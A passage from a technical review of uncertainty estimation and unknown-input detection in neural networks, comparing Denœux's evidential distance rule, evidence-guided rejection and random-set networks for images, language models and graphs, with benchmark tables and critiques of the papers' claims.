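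House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. A less favorable result comes from *probly* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. It tests them on unknown images both near to and far from the known classes. Two evidential models were among the worst performers, as they were in its other tests. Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, clearly beat a single ordinary network.

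*Probly* provides evidence against the Dirichlet design. It does not test the distance-based layer of Tong and colleagues, which has yet to be tested in a comparison of this size.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more generally that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to give, not whether the input belongs to any of the classes. Uncertainty about a model's parameters also shrinks as known data accumulate, although unknown inputs do not become any less likely. Denœux's rule partly escapes this objection. Adding more pictures of cats and dogs leaves a distant image far from all of them, so its nearest neighbors still leave most of the mass on the frame. But this holds only if the image is distant in the space where the program measures distance.

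### New images with familiar features

A network trained to tell cats from dogs keeps the features that separate the two, and its training doesn't require it to keep the rest. A fox may have the ears and muzzle that the network uses to recognize a dog, so its features can land among those of the dogs. At a distance of 0.3 from a dog prototype, the fox gets the same masses as a dog at that distance would, with little mass left on the frame. The formula works correctly, but the distance is computed from features that no longer contain the evidence that this is a new animal.

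Center loss is a training method that pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster. This helps to separate the known classes, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that center loss hurts the detection of unknown inputs.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports measurements of the problem on classes that closely resemble each other. Chen, Xiao and Fang divided bird species and aircraft variants into known and unknown halves, then counted how often a classifier accepted unknown images that it had assigned to a known class with at least 90% confidence. On aircraft, they replaced an older feature network, ResNet50, with a stronger one, DINOv2. The share of known images that the classifier accepted and labeled correctly rose from 10% to 50%, but the share of high-confidence unknown images that it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%.

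Their own method tests whether there is enough evidence to assign the image to the winning class. It checks that the image lies close to training examples of that class, that no other class is about as close, that the surrounding examples mostly share the label, and that the class's center is clearly nearer than the other classes' centers. The score is the lowest result among these checks, so a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. The method then adds the residual, which measures how much of the image's features the known data cannot account for. It uses no mass functions, but like Denœux's method it draws evidence from distances to training examples.

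Chen and colleagues report both sides of the trade. The first number in each cell is the percentage of known images refused, and the second is the percentage of confident unknowns caught:

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 23.8 / 55.8 | 47.5 / 13.1 | 26.3 / 23.7 |
| ViM, based on the residual | 39.1 / 74.2 | 83.7 / 97.1 | 13.0 / 47.5 |
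| Chen and colleagues | 41.1 / 80.2 | 69.8 / 92.9 | 23.8 / 66.4 |

The softmax row looks worse than it would on all unknowns, because these images were selected for the classifier's confidence, and a confidence threshold is bound to miss such images. The same threshold caught 83.7% of all the unknown birds. But the confident errors matter most in a system that sends only doubtful cases to a person for review.

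Chen and colleagues also compared the methods when each rejected the same share of known images, and theirs accepted the fewest confident unknowns on all three datasets. But catching 93% of the confident unknown aircraft still meant rejecting 70% of the known aircraft.

No single kind of distance is reliable for all unknown images. At matched refusal rates, a test using only the residual accepted 34% of the unknown bird images that had been classified confidently, but only 7% of the aircraft images. A fixed combination of the residual and the class-by-class checks accepted 19% of each. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the balance between the two separately for each dataset, using only known images. On ImageNet, their rule gives the residual 80% of the weight.

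## Networks that learn masses over sets of classes

Denœux's rule calculates masses from distances, whereas Fabio Cuzzolin, Shireen Manchingal and others at Oxford Brookes University train a network to output the beliefs directly. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for images. A random set is a set drawn at random, and on a finite list of classes the probabilities of the possible sets form a mass function.

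An ordinary classifier has one output per class, and its softmax makes them sum to 1. A random-set network has an output for each of many sets of classes, such as {cat}, {dog} and {cat, dog}. Each output is the belief in that set, a number between 0 and 1. Möbius inversion turns the beliefs into masses, and the class with the highest pignistic probability is the prediction. The layers below the output can come from any existing image network.

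### Choosing the sets

A hundred classes have about 10^30 subsets, too many for a network to have an output for each. Manchingal and colleagues therefore keep one output for each class and add outputs for only K larger sets. They call K the budget, and set it to 20 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

The added sets contain classes whose images look alike to an ordinary network. The researchers run the training images through such a network and compress each image's features to three numbers, using a method that keeps similar images close together. For each class, they fit an ellipsoid that covers about 95% of its images. The score of a set of classes is

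overlap(A) = volume shared by all its ellipsoids / volume covered by any of them.

The K sets with the highest scores are added to the budget. The search starts with pairs, goes on to triples, and stops when larger sets no longer change the top K. Stopping early is safe because adding a class to a set can't increase the shared volume or reduce the total, so it can't raise the score.

On CIFAR-10, the network with 20 larger sets classified 93.53% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.66% for a network with every subset. It was also better at detecting images from other collections. Manchingal and colleagues suggest that having an output for every subset makes it harder for the network to learn.

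### Learning from single labels

Each training image has a single label, so the researchers have to convert it into beliefs. For a picture of a cat, the target is 1 for every set that contains "cat" and 0 for every other set. With the budget {cat}, {dog}, {horse} and {cat, dog}, the targets are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Training compares each output b with its target t by binary cross-entropy,

−[t · log b + (1 − t) · log(1 − b)],

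and averages the result over all sets and images.

This treats the outputs separately, so they can contradict one another. If the network gives 0.6 to {cat}, 0.5 to {dog} and 0.9 to {cat, dog}, the mass on the pair is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2. The full loss therefore has two penalties:

loss = cross-entropy + α · (total size of the negative masses) + β · (excess of the total mass over 1).

Both weights are usually 0.001, because larger values lowered the accuracy. The penalties discourage invalid masses but do not rule them out, so after training the program sets any negative masses to zero and, if the total is below 1, assigns the remainder to the whole frame.

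The targets contain no ignorance. A belief of 1 in every set that includes "cat" means certainty in "cat", with all the mass on {cat}. No training image has a target with mass on {cat, dog}.

The ideal outputs form an ordinary probability distribution even when images are ambiguous. Suppose that among blurry images that look alike, 60% are cats and 40% are dogs. Cross-entropy is lowest when each output equals how often its set contains the true class, which is 0.6 for {cat}, 0.4 for {dog} and 1 for the pair. The mass on the pair is then 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. A set's frequency is always the sum of its classes' frequencies, so every set of two or more classes gets zero mass, and both penalties are zero as well.

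Mass on larger sets should vanish where training images are plentiful, since ignorance ought to disappear as evidence accumulates. Where images are scarce, the loss does not encourage more mass on larger sets. Such mass appears only when the output for a set does not match the outputs for its members. This mismatch may well be greater for unfamiliar images, because training has not corrected it there. It could then serve as a warning, but experiments are needed to test this.

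### Entropy and width

Manchingal and colleagues measure uncertainty in two ways. The first is the entropy of the pignistic probabilities,

H = −(the sum of BetP(c) · log BetP(c) over all classes c),

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The second is the width, Pl − Bel, for the predicted class. It equals the total mass on larger sets that contain that class. The researchers read belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability, the reading that Smets rejected, so the width is the range of probabilities for the predicted class that the masses allow.

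Suppose a network with the four-set budget above examines three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for {cat} | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Output for {dog} | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Output for {horse} | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Output for {cat, dog} | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mass on {cat, dog} | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mass on the frame | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Pignistic probability of cat, dog, horse | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
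| Entropy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Width for cat | 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The first two images have the same pignistic probabilities and entropy but different widths. The first output means that cat and dog are equally likely, while most of the mass in the second means only that the animal is one or the other. For the third image, every output is low, which leaves a mass of −0.02 on the pair. The program sets this to zero and moves the missing 0.94 to the frame. An ideal network would respond this way to an unknown animal, but training never included such a case.

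### Results on images

Manchingal and colleagues compared their network with five others: two Bayesian networks, LB-BNN and FSVI, which represent uncertainty about their weights; a deep ensemble of five networks; an "epistemic neural network" (ENN), a related ensemble method; and a plain network with softmax. All of them used the ResNet50 design. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The last three columns give the AUROC, in percent, for telling known images from unknown ones. The unknown images were house numbers and scene photographs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-O for networks trained on ImageNet.

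| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, ImageNet | House numbers | Scenes | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set | 93.53 | 79.92 | 0.0484 | 0.1416 | 94.91 | 97.39 | 60.38 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.73 | 78.77 | 0.0482 | 0.1940 | 93.84 | 94.25 | 55.37 |
| Plain | 92.08 | 78.56 | 0.0669 | 0.4004 | 93.11 | 87.75 | 54.28 |
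| ENN | 91.55 | 71.82 | 0.0556 | 0.5961 | 92.76 | 85.67 | 54.67 |
| LB-BNN | 89.95 | 72.48 | 0.0585 | 0.5812 | 88.14 | 82.21 | 41.08 |
| FSVI | 80.29 | 62.56 | 0.0521 | 0.3890 | 80.59 | 74.27 | 50.55 |

The random-set network leads in every column except calibration error on CIFAR-10, where the deep ensemble's is very slightly lower, although Manchingal and colleagues write that the random-set network has the lowest. The ensemble comes closest overall, trailing by about one percentage point in accuracy and on house numbers. Matching an ensemble with a single network is still useful, since the single network took 113 minutes to train and the ensemble took 427.

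The comparison of prediction times is less believable. Manchingal and colleagues report 1.9 milliseconds per image for their network and over 13 seconds for the ensemble. An ensemble of five networks should take about five times as long as one network, so most of the 13 seconds must come from something else. The large leads over the Bayesian networks also call for some caution, because every method had to use the same general training setup. They acknowledge that FSVI's developers had tuned it for a smaller network and that it performed unexpectedly badly here.

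On CIFAR-10, the random-set version was more accurate than the plain one with five of the six other network designs or starting points tested. The exception was a Vision Transformer, where the plain network scored 87.21% and the random-set version 86.75%.

House numbers and landscapes are easy unknowns for a network trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet-O is harder because its compilers kept only images that a classifier had confidently assigned to classes they don't belong to. The AUROC on ImageNet-O is 60.38, not far above guessing, and the average width barely changes, from 0.238 for known images to 0.272 for unknown ones. CIFAR-100 images fall in between. A network trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished them from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 88.01, but Manchingal and colleagues give no figures for the other methods on that test.

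Entropy and width responded differently when a network trained only on handwritten digits was given photographs of clothing. Its average entropy rose from 0.010 to 0.530, and the AUROC was 93.89, but its average width rose only from 0.001 to 0.070. The network was often uncertain, but this uncertainty mostly took the form of mass divided among single digits, not mass on larger sets, which is supposed to represent ignorance.

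The random-set network was also tested against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a mistake. Under the strongest version of one common attack, it still classified 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the three other networks tested classified 11% or less correctly. But this attack chooses its changes by following the gradient of the loss. Manchingal and colleagues explain that the gradient is zero for images that their network classifies correctly with great confidence, so the attack leaves those images unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that the network can resist an attack that does change them. An attacker could make such changes by computing them on another network.

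### Language models

A language model repeatedly chooses the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so it can use the same kind of output. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) motivates this with the sentence "Joe likes to play ...". A model might give baseball and basketball 0.5 each because Joe likes both, or because it has no information about which of the two he likes. The pignistic probabilities are the same, but the width for baseball is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

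A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need half a billion outputs just to cover every pair. Mubashar and colleagues group tokens with similar internal representations into 8,000 clusters and add one output for each cluster. This limits which sets the model can represent. If "baseball" and "chess" fall into different clusters, for example, the model has no output for the set containing just those two.

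Clusters also need a different formula for the masses. The budget includes a cluster of three tokens without its three pairs, and Möbius inversion fails if one simply leaves the pairs out. If a model is certain of one token in the cluster, the inversion would assign mass 1 to that token and mass 2 to the cluster. Mubashar and colleagues avoid this by computing the masses of the single tokens first and subtracting them from the belief in the cluster.

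Three models were fine-tuned on two sets of questions, with and without the new output layer. With the layer, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2. The test had 500 questions, so Mistral's gain is seven more correct answers. On questions about a story, the similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones rose by 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

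To imitate the conditions for a made-up answer, the researchers then paired stories with questions about other stories and replaced the choices in the science test with random ones. For the stories, the average width rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the ordinary model's entropy also roughly doubled, from 0.39 to 0.90, so the width had no clear advantage. For the science test, the average width rose only from 0.00 to 0.02, so the model's masses showed almost no ignorance even though the choices had nothing to do with the question. Mubashar and colleagues did not compare their method with other ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty.

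### Graphs and hierarchies

The results are weakest for graphs, where a network classifies each item partly by its links to others, such as citations between papers. In *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026) withheld some classes during training on nine data sets and tested whether the network could recognize them as unknown. They report "superior uncertainty quantification capabilities" in the abstract. But if we take the better score wherever they print two for a method, the random-set network comes second on four data sets, two of them by a hundredth of a percentage point, and first on none. On a network of patents, its AUROC of 49.3 is no better than guessing. Later in the paper, they say the method should not be considered uniformly superior.

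They also tested it on traffic scenes from two collections, ROAD and nuScenes, where the items are road users and other objects. The AUROC figures, in percent, were:

| Test | Plain network, entropy | Random-set, entropy | Random-set, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD, two classes withheld | 42.5 | 66.2 | 34.2 |
| nuScenes, two classes withheld | 46.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 |
| Trained on ROAD, unknown objects from nuScenes | 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.3 |

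A figure below 50 means that unknown objects usually look more certain than known ones. On ROAD, the average width was 0.094 for known classes and 0.017 for the withheld ones. The belief therefore narrowed when the network met an unseen class, although Woodley and colleagues present this result as a sign that it spreads out. In the last test, the random-set network was almost always more confident about the foreign objects than about familiar ones. It did slightly better than the plain network, but neither is usable as a warning system.

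The new output layer did help in other respects. On nuScenes, it raised accuracy on the known classes from 41.8% to 59.3%. On ROAD, it reduced the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.132 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

One of their experiments makes it unclear how much of the benefit comes from the larger sets. On two of the data sets, a network with outputs only for single classes had the highest average AUROC, although adding larger sets made the results steadier and produced the best single run. This network still differs from a plain one because its outputs are separate and need not sum to 1, and that difference might also explain part of the improvement in the image tests. Manchingal and colleagues found that a few larger sets gave better accuracy than none on CIFAR-10, but they did not report the same comparison for detecting unknown images.

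*A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) extends the method to labels on two levels, such as "maple" and "tree". Accuracy on the finer labels stayed at about 86% on CIFAR-100. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it rose from 79.0% to as much as 85.1%, and the calibration error fell from 0.034 to about 0.009. The system also uses fuzzy logic to keep the two levels consistent, so these results do not show how much the sets contributed.

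Cuzzolin co-authored all these papers, which cover images, language, graphs and hierarchies. A test by another group, with baselines tuned by people who favor them, would be stronger evidence.

### Ignorance within a closed frame

Manchingal's 2025 thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning*, aims at models that can recognize the limits of their own knowledge. Its treatment of the empty set shows a limit to that aim. Manchingal leaves the empty set out because every training image belongs to a known class, so no label could train the network to assign mass to the possibility that none of the classes applies.

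The network therefore works in a closed world. If it is trained on cats, dogs and horses and then given a picture of a fox, the most ignorance it can express is mass 1 on {cat, dog, horse}. This assignment leaves open which of the three animals is in the picture, but it still wrongly implies that one of them is.

To make the network reject the fox, a user has to add a separate rule, such as a threshold on the entropy or the width. An AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so it does not show how many known images a particular threshold would reject. Choosing a good threshold is easier with examples of unknown classes, as the plankton study found, but the network was designed to work without them.

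Manchingal and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. They used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to calibrate a version that outputs a set of classes, so that it would contain the right class about 95% of the time. The guarantee applies to new images from the same source as the calibration images. It can't cover the fox, because no set of known classes includes "fox".

Evidential deep learning, the Dirichlet-based method in the previous section, is a different approach. Manchingal and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman that many of the method's usual loss functions do not ensure that reported ignorance shrinks as training data grows. Mubashar and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks*, mention another problem, "zero-evidence regions" in which such a network cannot learn from some training examples.

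Random-set networks do not use those loss functions, but they too must learn ignorance from labels that express none. Denœux's distance rule has an advantage here because it computes ignorance with a formula. On the ROAD scenes, the random-set network's width moved in the wrong direction. Adding an output for "none of these" would require examples from outside the known classes, just as training a garbage class does.
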